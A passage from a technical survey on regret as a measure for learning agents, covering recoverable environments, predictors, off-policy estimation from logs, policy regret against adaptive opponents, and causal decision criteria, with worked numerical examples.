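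Leike solves this by restricting the environments. He compares an agent that follows the best policy from the beginning with one that follows the worst policy up to round t and then switches to the best. The environment is recoverable if the difference between their expected future values shrinks to zero as t grows. He proves that in a recoverable environment, a policy has sublinear regret if the expected gap between its future value and the best possible future value shrinks to zero.

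The theorem also needs conditions on how the agent discounts later rewards. Recovery is easier for an agent whose planning horizon grows over time, because 50 rounds of repairs take up all of a 50-round horizon but only 5% of a 1,000-round horizon. But the horizon must grow more slowly than the number of rounds played, or the agent might repeatedly spend a fixed share of its life exploring.

Another approach, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, lets the agent hand a decision to an advisor, whose action then affects the environment as if the agent had taken it. The advisor supplies the knowledge that the agent in the heaven and hell example lacks. A regret bound for such an agent applies to the agent and its advisor together.

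Whether a situation contains a trap may depend on what counts as a round. In a drug trial where each round is a new patient, the policy can recover from a fatal prescription because the next patient's prospects are unchanged. The same prescription is a trap for a policy that manages a single patient's treatment.

### An environment that runs the agent's program

Sublinear regret may also be impossible when the environment can predict the agent's choice. Oesterheld and colleagues show this with their Simplified Adversarial Offer problem, in which the agent chooses between two options. Option a₀ always gives a reward of 1/2. Option a₁ gives a reward of 1 if the agent's program, run on this same problem, chooses a₀, and 0 otherwise.

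Suppose the program is deterministic, so a second run always gives the same choice, and let f be the share of rounds in which it chooses a₀. It earns 1/2 in each of those rounds. In the other rounds it chooses a₁ and earns nothing, because the program did not choose a₀. It therefore earns an average of f/2 per round.

For external regret, the potential rewards stay as they were. Always taking a₀ would have paid 1/2 per round. Always taking a₁ would have paid 1 in every round in which the agent chose a₀, which gives an average of f. The regret per round is therefore

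max(1/2, f) − f/2.

| Share of rounds with a₀ | Earnings per round | Comparator per round | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Regret never falls below 1/4 per round, so it grows linearly for every deterministic agent. Regret also ranks agents wrongly for anyone who cares about reward. Always choosing a₀ earns the most, but it has the same regret as always choosing a₁, which earns nothing. The agent with the least regret chooses a₀ half the time and earns 1/4, half of what it could have earned.

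This happens because the comparator's total depends on the policy. The more often the agent takes a₀, the higher the total credited to a₁. But no deterministic agent could collect that reward of 1, since a₁ yields 1 only when the agent doesn't take it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that this part of the rule never affects a reward that the agent receives. An agent that passes their test learns to choose a₀ almost always, because the hypothesis that recommends a₀ and predicts a reward of 1/2 is right every time.

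Randomising changes the result, provided that the environment can't predict the random numbers. Let the program choose a₀ with probability p, and let the environment run its own copy of the program with separate random numbers. The copy chooses a₀ with probability p whatever the agent does in that round, so a₁ now pays p on average. The agent earns

p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × p

per round, and its regret is max(1/2, p) minus that amount.

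| Probability of a₀ | Earnings per round | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.5625 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An agent that tosses a fair coin now has no regret on average. More generally, Oesterheld and colleagues note that algorithms such as Exp4, a bandit method that randomises its choices, can guarantee sublinear regret once the agent has a source of noise independent of the environment. But policies still rank differently by regret than by reward. The coin-tosser earns 0.5, while an agent that chooses a₀ three quarters of the time earns 0.5625 but has more regret.

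Oesterheld and colleagues concede that, in practice, artificial agents can nearly always randomise independently. To predict such an agent exactly, an adversary would need its source code, the state of the machine that generates its pseudo-random numbers, and the content of any unpredictable input, such as a video stream. They still object to building the assumption of independent randomisation into a theory of rational choice, because an agent might not have access to independent randomness. They also find it implausible to require randomisation merely to keep regret low, since low regret can mean low reward.

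This objection is weak for most bandit tests, because nothing in the environment runs the agent's program. It is stronger when other parties have a copy of the agent. How regret ranks policies that someone predicts, as in Newcomb's problem, is a larger question for later.

### What one observation per round can show

An agent can learn each arm's mean reward, which is all that pseudo-regret requires, by pulling one arm at a time. Regret against the arm with the highest reward in each round also depends on how the arms' rewards vary together. For example, two arms that each give a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability might always give the same reward, give independent rewards, or always give different rewards. An agent that pulls either arm 1,000 times collects a total reward of 500 on average in all three cases, but its regret against the best arm in each round differs.

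| | Always the same | Independent | Always different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of each arm | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pseudo-regret | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average external regret, 1,000 rounds | 0 | about 9 | about 13 |
| Average regret against the best arm in each round, 1,000 rounds | 0 | 250 | 500 |

If the arms always agree, the agent couldn't have done better in any round. If they always differ, a perfectly informed agent would have won every round, and the regret is 1/2 per round. External regret also varies between the three cases, but only by chance, and the effect of chance on the per-round average disappears over a long run.

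No amount of data from the bandit problem can distinguish the three cases, because the agent sees only one arm per round and each arm looks like a fair coin. In the terms of Bareinboim and colleagues, experiments that set one action at a time provide information only about doing, which covers each arm's mean reward. The joint behaviour of the arms belongs to imagining.

The means do limit the regret measured against the better headline for each visitor. With click rates of 60% for headline A and 50% for headline B, at least 60% of visitors would click on one or both. The share is exactly 60% if everyone who would click on B would also click on A, and it rises to 100% if only 10% of visitors would click on both. The regret of always showing A is therefore between 0 and 0.4 clicks per visitor.

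That range matters to editors considering personalising the page. At the lower end, personalisation cannot increase clicks. At the upper end, 40% of visitors would click on B but not on A, although the editors would still need a way to recognise them. Once the editors have a visible characteristic, such as the visitor's device, they can compare the policy with the best headline for each kind of visitor. That comparison again needs only means, one for each combination of headline and device.

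### Estimating regret from logs

A company with a live website has a log of what each visitor saw and did. If the software chose what to show partly at random and stored the probability of each choice, the company can use the log to estimate what a different policy would have earned.

The standard method is inverse propensity scoring. The propensity is the probability with which the software chose the option that it did choose. The method divides each reward by its propensity, so that a reward from an option with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times. With n rounds, rewards rₜ and propensities qₜ(a), the estimate for always using arm a is

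(1/n) · Σ rₜ / qₜ(a), summed over the rounds in which the software chose a.

Suppose the software chose an arm with probability 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds. It used the arm 100 times, and the arm succeeded 60 times. The estimate is (60 / 0.1) / 1,000 = 0.6.

Dividing 60 by 100 gives the same answer here, but the method is useful when the probabilities differ between visitors. Suppose 500 visitors use phones and 500 use computers. If everyone saw headline A, 80% of phone users and 40% of computer users would click it, which is 60% overall. The software shows A to phone users with probability 0.9 and to computer users with probability 0.1.

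| | Saw headline A | Clicked | Clicks ÷ propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 450 | 360 | 400 |
| Computer | 50 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 500 | 380 | 600 |

The simple average is 380/500 = 0.76, which is too high because most of the people who saw A were phone users. Dividing by the propensities gives the correct figure, 600/1,000 = 0.6. This works because the software recorded how likely each choice was. If people made the choices for reasons nobody recorded, the log may be confounded, which is a problem for causal metrics.

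Large weights make the estimate noisy. In the example with 60 successes, the standard error is about 0.075, compared with about 0.015 if all 1,000 visitors had seen that arm. *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods* (2026) describes how companies usually handle this noise. They screen new algorithms on old logs, then make the final decision with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to one version or the other.

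The noise in the estimated success rate carries over to the estimate of regret. Suppose that in the other 900 rounds the software used a second arm, which succeeded 450 times. The software's total reward was 510 and the first arm would have earned an estimated 600, so the estimated regret is 90. Its standard error is about 73, so the true value could easily be 20 or 160. Having many arms also biases the estimate upward. If ten arms are equally good, the highest of their ten noisy estimates will usually be above the true mean, so a policy with no regret will appear to have some.

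Inverse propensity scoring fails where the propensity is zero. If the software never showed headline C, the log is compatible with any click rate for C from 0 to 1. Software that always picks the option with the highest score leaves many such gaps in its log, even after serving millions of visitors.

Ranking two policies takes less evidence than calculating the regret of either. *Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) compares a new policy with the one in production, and requires positive propensities only for actions that the two policies choose with different probabilities. If both always show A to phone users, those users contribute nothing to the difference between the policies, and the log can omit them. The comparator cancels when one policy's regret is subtracted from the other's, but calculating either regret requires data on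 every arm that might be the best one.

Policies that learn as they go are harder to evaluate because their later choices depend on results missing from the log. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) combines estimates from ordinary A/B test logs with simulations to examine whether the logs contain enough evidence to justify switching to an adaptive policy. Its conclusions apply to single decisions about each person, not to long sequences in which one decision changes the situation for the next.

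### When one person's treatment affects another

These estimates also assume that each person's outcome depends only on that person's own treatment, which statisticians call the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). *Scalable Network-Aware Experiment Design for Two-Sided Marketplaces* (2026) describes how this assumption fails on online platforms, where people influence their friends and sellers compete for the same buyers.

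Suppose a marketplace runs an experiment that gives half its sellers a more prominent position. Those sellers go from 10 sales a day to 12, and the others drop from 10 to 8, because the number of buyers hasn't changed. The experiment suggests that prominence is worth 4 sales a day per seller. But if every seller got the prominent position, each would still make 10 sales, so adopting the policy for everyone would gain nothing. An analyst who used the experiment to score the old policy would calculate a regret of 4 sales a day per seller, when the actual regret is zero.

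Interference can also make a difference look too small. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a field experiment on a live video platform whose recommendation system learns from all users. When users in the treatment group watch more of certain videos, those videos may rise in the control group's rankings too. The two groups then behave more alike, which shrinks the measured difference. The platform updates its models in batches, which delays this effect but doesn't rule it out. The paper therefore presents its estimates as lower bounds on how strongly the system adapts to the intervention.

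If giving everyone the new system would raise viewing time from 10 to 12 minutes, but the control group has already risen to 10.5, the experiment finds a gain of 1.5 minutes instead of 2. This lower bound is enough to rank the new system above the old one, but it understates the regret of keeping the old one.

The usual group sizes create a further difficulty. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) notes that typically a small share of users gets the new model while the majority stays with the old one. If the new model learns from data shared between the groups, it learns mostly from reactions to the old model, which would no longer be true after a full launch.

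One remedy is to assign treatments to whole clusters of people who affect one another and estimate the difference between treating everyone and treating no one. *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference* (2025) does this and also allows treatment effects to carry over between periods. The comparator is then a policy for the whole population. Estimating its reward requires a model of who affects whom and how today's treatment changes tomorrow's conditions.

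## Policy regret: counting how the environment would have responded

In the marketplace and video-platform experiments, the data recorded only how people and software responded to the policy in use. External regret holds those responses fixed and changes only the agent's actions. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) argues that this makes regret misleading when the environment adapts. Its alternative, policy regret, compares the agent's total reward with what the agent would have earned by following the comparator from the first round, including how the environment would have responded.

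Marinov gives the example of a newspaper's website that chooses which advertiser's ad to display. Each advertiser runs its own learning algorithm, and only the advertiser whose ad appeared gets feedback. Suppose advertiser A always earns the site 0.5 per visitor, while advertiser B earns 0.3 for its first 100 displays and 0.7 after that. The site tries each 50 times and then shows A to the rest of its 1,000 visitors, earning 490 in total.

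B never got past its first 100 displays, so at every point in this run it would have earned 0.3. Measured against those rewards, A was the best choice, and the site's external regret is 500 − 490 = 10. But if the site had shown B from the start, it would have earned 100 × 0.3 + 900 × 0.7 = 660, so its policy regret is 660 − 490 = 170.

To write both measures in one notation, let xₜ(a₁, …, aₜ) be the reward in round t after the agent has taken the actions a₁ to aₜ. Then, over T rounds,

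external regret = maxₐ Σₜ xₜ(a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, **a**) − Σₜ xₜ(a₁, …, aₜ)

policy regret = maxₐ Σₜ xₜ(**a**, …, **a**, **a**) − Σₜ xₜ(a₁, …, aₜ).

External regret and policy regret use the same total for the agent but calculate the comparator's total differently. At each step, external regret replaces only the current action and keeps the agent's real history, while policy regret replaces the history too. The two measures are equal in an oblivious environment, where past actions don't affect later outcomes.

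Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that external regret compares the agent to an impossible situation, in which the environment reacts to one sequence of actions while the agent plays another. For example, suppose that after a certain action the environment gives no reward in the next round, whatever the agent does. An agent that always repeats this action collects almost no reward, but its external regret stays constant, because every alternative is also scored as getting no reward after the first round.

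The comparator's total no longer depends on what the agent did, so it again cancels out of a comparison between two policies. Within one environment, policy regret therefore ranks policies in the same order as expected total reward.

### An environment that never forgets

No bandit algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adaptive environment. Arora and colleagues prove this by taking any policy and an arm that it chooses in the first round with probability p. From the second round on, the environment gives every action a reward of 0 if the agent began with that arm, and 1 otherwise.

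The agent then loses an average of p(T − 1), because it could have collected 1 in every later round by starting with another arm and staying with it. With two arms, any policy must choose one arm first with probability at least one half, so over 1,000 rounds it loses an average of about 500 or more in some environment of this kind. Its external regret is zero, because no single later action would have changed its reward.

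As in the heaven and hell example, the learner can be trapped, here by the environment's memory. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) extends the construction to games with changing states, using an opponent that responds only to the learner's policy in the first episode. The learner could do better against this opponent only if it could "go back in time and select a different policy".

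Such an environment is extreme, but cooperative partners cause a similar problem. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner in a repeated game, even if each partner is certain to cooperate with some fixed strategy.

### Playing in blocks

The guarantee holds again if the environment has a bounded memory, meaning that each reward depends only on the current action and the m actions before it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari divide the rounds into blocks of length τ, longer than m, and have the agent repeat one arm throughout each block. During the first m rounds of a block, rewards may still depend on actions from the previous block. After that, the arm gives the same reward it would have given if the agent had always played it.

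An ordinary bandit algorithm can therefore treat each block as a single round and learn from the block's average reward. If R(J) is its bound on external regret over J rounds, the new algorithm's policy regret is at most

τ · R(T/τ) + mT/τ + τ.

The first term is the regret from learning, multiplied by τ because every mistake now lasts a whole block. The second covers the rounds at the start of each block, and the third covers an incomplete block at the end. Longer blocks raise the first term and lower the second. If R(J) is about √J and m is 1, these two terms are equal when τ = T^(1/3), and the total is on the order of T^(2/3).

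Over a million rounds, there are 10,000 blocks of 100 rounds each. Ignoring constants, learning adds 100 × √10,000 = 10,000 to the regret, and the block starts add another 10,000. The usual √T rate for an oblivious environment would give 1,000. Regret per round still shrinks towards zero, but more slowly.

A penalty for switching arms is the simplest case of memory, with m = 1, and it already makes the slower rate unavoidable for a bandit agent. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir explain why in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), using a construction in which the rewards drift over time, so the agent learns which of two arms is better only by switching between them. Suppose each switch carries a penalty of 1 and the better arm's reward is higher by T^(−1/3) per round, which is 0.01 when T is a million rounds. Finding the better arm takes on the order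 of T^(2/3) = 10,000 switches, for a total penalty of about 10,000. An agent that switches far less often can't identify the better arm and loses about 0.01 in each of the million rounds, also about 10,000 in total.

An agent that sees every arm's reward after each round can keep its policy regret to order √T despite switching costs. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that, even with this full information, regret can still grow as T^(2/3) in other environments with bounded memory.

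Their proof for switching costs lets rewards drift outside a fixed range. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) establishes the rate for losses between 0 and 1, up to logarithmic factors, and Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, settles those factors. For K arms and long runs, the best achievable worst-case total is of the order of

K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / (log(2 + T/K))^(2/3).

Repeating one arm throughout each block is therefore slightly wasteful. Gan's algorithm switches arms at random times within a block and gives more weight to the rewards just before and after a switch, which are the most informative for comparing the two arms. For two arms and a million rounds, the logarithmic factor is about 5.6, although unknown constants could offset some of this gain.

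### Low regret of one kind, high regret of the other

An agent can't always have both low policy regret and low external regret, even though policy regret looks like a stricter version of external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an environment where no agent can keep both low. The agent chooses between 0 and 1, and the reward depends on its current action and the two before it. If the previous two actions were both 1, choosing 1 gives a reward of 0.5 and choosing 0 gives a reward of 1. Otherwise, both actions give 0.

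The figures below are averages per round over a long run.

| Repeated sequence | Reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

An agent that always plays 1 earns the most possible in the long run, but it has high external regret because, after each pair of 1s, a 0 would have paid twice as much. The regret calculation therefore treats always playing 0 as worth 1 per round, although an agent that does this earns nothing. The agent at the bottom of the table always plays 0 and has no external regret.

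Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that any sequence with sublinear external regret has linear policy regret, and vice versa. They also state in the proof that play with sublinear external regret earns almost nothing. This is too strong, since repeating 1, 1, 0 earns a third of a point per round. The theorem still holds because no sequence with sublinear external regret can earn more than a third per round in the long run, while always playing 1 earns a half. All this applies to the version in the paper's appendix. The version in the main text also rewards runs of 0s, and there an agent that repeats 1, 1, 0, 0 has neither kind of regret.

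So anyone scoring policies in adaptive environments has to choose between the two measures, because sometimes no policy does well on both.

The same paper argues that the conflict may not arise when the other party pursues its own interests. It considers two players who both use stable learning algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if replacing the opponent's last few actions (m of them) barely changes what it does next. Many standard algorithms qualify. For multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well, the changes add up to at most about m√T over T rounds. With m = 3 and a million rounds, that is an average of at most about 0.003 per round.

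Against a stable opponent, a player's policy regret is at most its external regret plus a term proportional to that total change. This is because including the opponent's response in the comparator makes little difference when the opponent hardly responds to recent actions.

The result has two limits. For opponents with long memories, the 2018 definition replaces only the agent's last m actions and keeps the earlier history fixed, so it misses changes in the opponent's behaviour that build up over hundreds of rounds. The stability condition also excludes opponents that respond strongly to the last move, such as tit-for-tat.

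### Tit-for-tat

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting means refusing to cooperate. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, use these rewards for the agent, and the opponent's are symmetrical:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.6 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 1.0 | 0.2 |

Tit-for-tat is the policy of cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. When two players both follow it, they cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 each per round. External regret holds the opponent's moves fixed, so an agent that always defected would have earned 1.0 per round against an opponent that always cooperated. Tit-for-tat therefore has an external regret of 0.4 per round, and its cumulative regret grows linearly.

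Each time an agent cooperates, its regret against always defecting grows by 0.4 if the opponent cooperated in that round and by 0.2 if the opponent defected. An agent with sublinear external regret therefore has to stop cooperating almost entirely. Two such agents end up defecting against each other and earn 0.2 per round, a third of what two tit-for-tat players earn.

An agent that always defects against tit-for-tat actually gets 1.0 once and 0.2 from then on. The next table compares the two policies over 100 rounds against this opponent. Policy regret is measured against the two fixed actions. The last column uses the best possible comparator, which cooperates for 99 rounds, defects in the last one and earns 60.4.

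| Agent's policy | Reward | External regret | Policy regret | Regret against the best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Always defect | 20.8 | 0 | 39.2 | 39.6 |

External regret puts the two policies in the opposite order from reward, and both versions of policy regret put them in the same order.

### Repeated Policy Regret

The last column of the table follows the definition that Liu and colleagues propose for repeated games. Let π be the agent's policy, σ the opponents' policies and W(π, σ) the agent's expected total reward when they play each other. Then

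Repeated Policy Regret = max W(π′, σ) − W(π, σ),

where the maximum covers every comparator π′ in a permitted set. External regret holds the opponents' moves fixed. Repeated Policy Regret (RP-Regret for short) holds their policies fixed and works out which moves those policies would have produced against the comparator.

The comparators may also respond to opponents' moves and change over time, whereas the earlier papers mostly compare the agent with a single fixed action. The definition also does not limit how long one move can affect the game. Even if an opponent remembers only the last round, an early defection can start a chain of replies that continues beyond any fixed number of rounds.

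The comparator must change slowly from round to round, because otherwise no policy can keep RP-Regret sublinear in every case. Liu and colleagues show this with a game in which the agent guesses which side of a coin the opponent will show. In each round, the agent guesses one of the sides with a probability of at most one half, and the opponent may happen to show that side every time. The agent then gets at least half its guesses wrong on average, while a comparator that can change freely gets them all right, so the regret is at least 0.5 per round.

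A comparator with perfect memory can get around this restriction by counting the rounds and following one fixed rule that assigns a guess to each round number. The permitted set must therefore limit the comparator's memory as well.

The opponent's memory must also be limited. In another of the paper's games, an opponent opens with one of two signals. In round two, it copies the agent's first move if it gave one signal and does the opposite if it gave the other. It then repeats that move forever. For any agent, one of the signals makes permanent defection at least 50% likely. With that signal, the agent averages at most 2.5 per round, while a comparator that made the right opening move would get at least 3.

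This opponent needs to remember only the last round, because it can work out what to do next from its own last move. Limiting the number of rounds an opponent remembers is therefore not enough. Liu and colleagues instead require its memory to fade exponentially. For some constant γ below 1, whenever two histories agree on the last L rounds, the probability of any action after one history must be at least 1 − γ^(L+1) times its probability after the other.

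Ordinary tit-for-tat breaks this condition, since it cooperates with probability 1 after cooperation and 0 after defection. A noisy version that cooperates with probability 0.9 after cooperation and 0.1 after defection satisfies it if γ is at least 8/9.

### Three ways to minimise it

RP-Regret is hard to minimise even within these limits. Calculating the expected reward involves multiplying the probabilities of moves in successive rounds, so improving the policy step by step can stop at a policy that is not the best one. Liu and colleagues propose three algorithms.

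If an optimiser can solve such problems outright, the limits on memory and on the comparator are enough to achieve sublinear RP-Regret. However, that optimiser may need an impractical amount of computation.

Another algorithm minimises a simpler quantity, local RP-Regret, which measures what the agent would have gained by deviating in one round and following its own policy in all the others. After each round, it adjusts the policy slightly in the direction that would have increased the reward from such a deviation. With two players, its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8, so it covers only opponents whose probability of cooperating shifts by no more than 1/15, or about 7 percentage points, whatever the agent does.

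The remaining algorithm minimises RP-Regret itself. It treats the last M rounds of play as the state of the game and optimises how often each combination of state and action occurs, which makes the problem tractable. It requires opponents to change their policies slowly and every player to give each action some minimum probability after every history. Noisy tit-for-tat meets these requirements, and always cooperating against it still earns more per round (0.54) than always defecting (0.28).

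Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm for local RP-Regret on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters each earn 1.0 if both hunt the stag and 0.5 if both hunt hares. If they choose differently, the stag hunter gets 0.1 and the hare hunter gets 0.8. Once both hunt the same animal, neither hunter gains by switching alone. In a single round, hunting the stag is better only if the other hunter does so with a probability above two thirds, so cautious players may settle for hares.

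Both players used the algorithm, starting from random policies and remembering one, two or three rounds. The researchers ran 10,000 games of 100,000 steps and report that minimising local RP-Regret led to the stag outcome more often. They chart average rewards but don't state how many games ended each way. Because the algorithm played only against itself, the experiment doesn't show how well it would do against a different kind of partner.

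Low RP-Regret doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Two players who always defect have no RP-Regret, because defecting is the best response to an opponent who will defect whatever happens. They earn 0.2 per round, while two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 and have a total RP-Regret of 0.4. RP-Regret measures how well an agent responded to the opponent it had, so it can't rank agents that faced different opponents. This limit also applies when every player in a group changes policy at once, because each player's opponents then change too.

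### What one run leaves open

Calculating policy regret requires knowing the rewards of untaken actions and how everyone else would have behaved if the agent had acted differently. Suppose an agent has cooperated with an opponent for 100 rounds and earned 60. The record of the game would be the same whether the opponent was playing tit-for-tat or would have cooperated regardless. In the first case, the best fixed action was to cooperate, so the agent's policy regret is 0. In the second, always defecting would have earned 100, so the policy regret is 40.

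The agent could defect once to find out. Against tit-for-tat, it loses little by doing so, because defecting and then returning to cooperation earns 1.0 over two rounds instead of 1.2. Against an opponent that never forgives, the agent would earn at most 0.2 in every later round.

Someone who controls the environment can avoid the problem by restarting it and running the comparator from the beginning. For a simulated opponent, policy regret is then as easy to calculate as reward. In a live market or a conversation with a person, the calculation depends on a model of how the other side would have responded, so two analysts with different models can get different regrets from the same log. The updates in Liu and colleagues' efficient algorithms also require the opponent's whole policy, including what it would have done after histories that didn't occur.

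People can also disagree about which comparators to use. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 100 rounds, and an agent guesses at random. It gets about 50 right, as it would by always guessing heads, so its regret against fixed actions is about zero. A comparator that guesses the opposite of the last result gets at least 99 right, so the agent's regret against it is about 49. Changing the comparator doesn't change how policies rank in this game, but it determines whether the agent meets a no-regret standard, and it changes the agent's total when a benchmark adds up regret over several games.

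### Reacting to actions and predicting policies

In Arora, Dekel and Tewari's definition, the reward is a function of the agent's actions, so two agents that take the same actions get the same rewards, whatever rules they used to choose them. In Liu and colleagues' version, the opponents also respond to the history of play. Both definitions cover an opponent that sees a defection and retaliates in the next round.

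Neither covers an environment that responds to the policy itself. A predictor with access to an agent's program can respond before the agent's first move, and can treat two agents differently even if they have always acted the same way. When rewards depend on the program, past actions no longer determine what a comparator would have received.

A newer definition, from *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026), includes some responses of this kind. The opponent's behaviour in each episode can depend on the learner's last m policies, including the current one. The comparator's reward is what the best fixed policy would earn once the opponent had settled into its response to that policy. Arora proves that an algorithm can keep this regret to about √T, ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors.

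The proof requires a bounded memory, observations that reveal enough about the state of the game, and a set of candidate models of how the opponent responds. It also requires that a small change in the learner's policy produce only a small change in the opponent's response. Newcomb's predictor violates this last condition if it fills the opaque box only when the agent's probability of one-boxing is above one half, since it then leaves the box empty at 0.499 and fills it at 0.501.

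## Causal metrics: scoring a choice by what it brings about

If a predictor fills the boxes before the agent acts, calculating regret requires deciding whether the comparator finds the same contents or different ones. Under causal decision theory, the comparator gets all the effects of acting differently, but everything the choice doesn't influence, including the contents of the boxes, stays the same.

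### Pseudo-regret as a causal score

In an ordinary bandit problem, pseudo-regret already meets this standard. The means in its formula are interventional means, E[Y | do(a)], and the agent can estimate them by trying the arms. If a website chooses between headlines A and B by coin toss, each headline goes to a similar group of visitors, so any lasting difference in clicks comes from the headlines. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives bandits as the typical machine-learning example of doing, as opposed to seeing or imagining.

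A score based on conditional means can be badly wrong. In the clinic with 100 patients, an evaluator who relied on the recovery rates in the files would expect 25 recoveries from giving everyone the weaker drug. The doctors achieved 20, so their regret would appear to be 5. Their actual regret against the best single drug is 20, because giving everyone the better drug would have cured 40.

### External regret when someone predicts the agent

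Suppose a perfect predictor reads an agent's program, forecasts its choices for the next 100 days of Newcomb's problem, and sets the contents of all 100 opaque boxes before the first day. An agent that takes only the opaque box every day collects $100,000,000. With the same boxes, taking both would have added $1,000 a day, so its external regret is $100,000. An agent that takes both boxes every day collects only $100,000. Its opaque boxes are all empty, so taking only the opaque box would have earned nothing, and its external regret is zero.

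A follower of CDT can accept both figures. Neither agent could have changed the contents of any box during the 100 days. The one-boxer passed up $1,000 a day, and the two-boxer took all the money available. On this view, blaming the two-boxer for the missing millions means blaming it for the predictor's decision. Critics reply that two-boxers end up much poorer, which is the usual argument for an evidential metric.

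The causal defence works only if the agent's actions don't influence the predictions. Suppose the predictor fills each day's box according to what the agent did the day before. Taking both boxes then gains $1,000 today but costs $1,000,000 tomorrow. A follower of CDT has to count that loss, so the right causal score is policy regret. The best plan is to take one box every day except the last.

The result also changes if a person chooses which program to install before the predictor reads it. Installing a one-boxing program causes the predictor to fill the boxes, so that program gets the higher causal score. Once the program is running, however, each of its daily decisions to one-box gets a lower causal score than taking both boxes would have. The two causal scores disagree because the first compares programs and the second compares individual actions.

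### A casino that reads its customers

Even without a predictor, a causal score depends on what the agent knows when it acts. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows this with a greedy casino. The casino has learned that drunk players prefer blinking slot machines and sober players prefer quiet ones, although the players don't realise it. Sensors detect whether a player is drunk, and the casino sets the odds so that the machine the player is likely to choose pays badly.

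In the version from Bareinboim and colleagues' 2026 introduction to causal reinforcement learning, the machines stand in pairs, one blinking and one quiet. The four situations in the table are equally likely, and the payouts are the probabilities of winning.

| Player | Blinking machine | Player's inclination | Machine 1 pays | Machine 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 2 | Machine 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
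| Sober | 1 | Machine 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Drunk | 2 | Machine 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Drunk | 1 | Machine 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The average chance of winning depends on how players choose:

- following the inclination: (0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.15
- choosing at random: 0.30 on either machine
- playing the other machine: (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.45

The law in this example requires a payout rate of at least 30%. State inspectors recruit players on the casino floor, send each one to a random machine, and find that the casino barely complies. Someone who watches ordinary players sees them win only 15% of the time. Neither has made a mistake, because the inspectors estimate interventional means and the observer estimates conditional means.

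Both sets of figures make the two machines look equally good. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran four standard bandit algorithms in the casino, including UCB and Thompson sampling, and none did better than random guessing. More rounds wouldn't have helped, because the algorithms search for the machine with the higher average payout, and the two machines have the same average.

### Choosing in light of an inclination

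Let x be the machine that the player is inclined to choose, and let Yₐ be the potential reward of machine a. The rule that Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose is to choose the a that maximises

E[Yₐ | x],

the average reward of a among players with that inclination.

| Inclination | Machine 1 | Machine 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Machine 2 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

They called this the regret decision criterion because it tests whether a player who is about to act would do better to act otherwise. The 2026 introduction renames it the counterfactual decision criterion. Despite its original name, it is a rule for choosing one action, not a measure of cumulative regret.

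With s again standing for the hidden factors, here the player's drunkenness and which machine is blinking, the average that the criterion maximises is

E[Yₐ | x] = Σₛ P(s | x) · E[Y | s, a].

The weights are P(s | x), where EDT would use P(s | a) and CDT would use P(s). The inclination therefore counts as evidence about the hidden factors, but the final action doesn't. An inclination towards machine 1 rules out two of the four situations, and they stay ruled out even if the agent plays machine 2. The criterion remains causal because the weights don't depend on the final action. A follower of CDT who notices an inclination should take it into account, like any other evidence that arrives before the choice.

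This makes no difference to what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. An inclination to take one box may be good evidence that the million is there, but CDT favours taking both boxes whatever the agent believes is in them.

The criterion assumes that the hidden factors stay the same when the player overrides the inclination. That is plausible for machines that only detect drunkenness. But if the casino learned that its customers now do the opposite of their inclinations, it could swap the payouts. The environment would then depend on the players' policy, and they would no longer earn the 0.45.

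### Interrupting the choice

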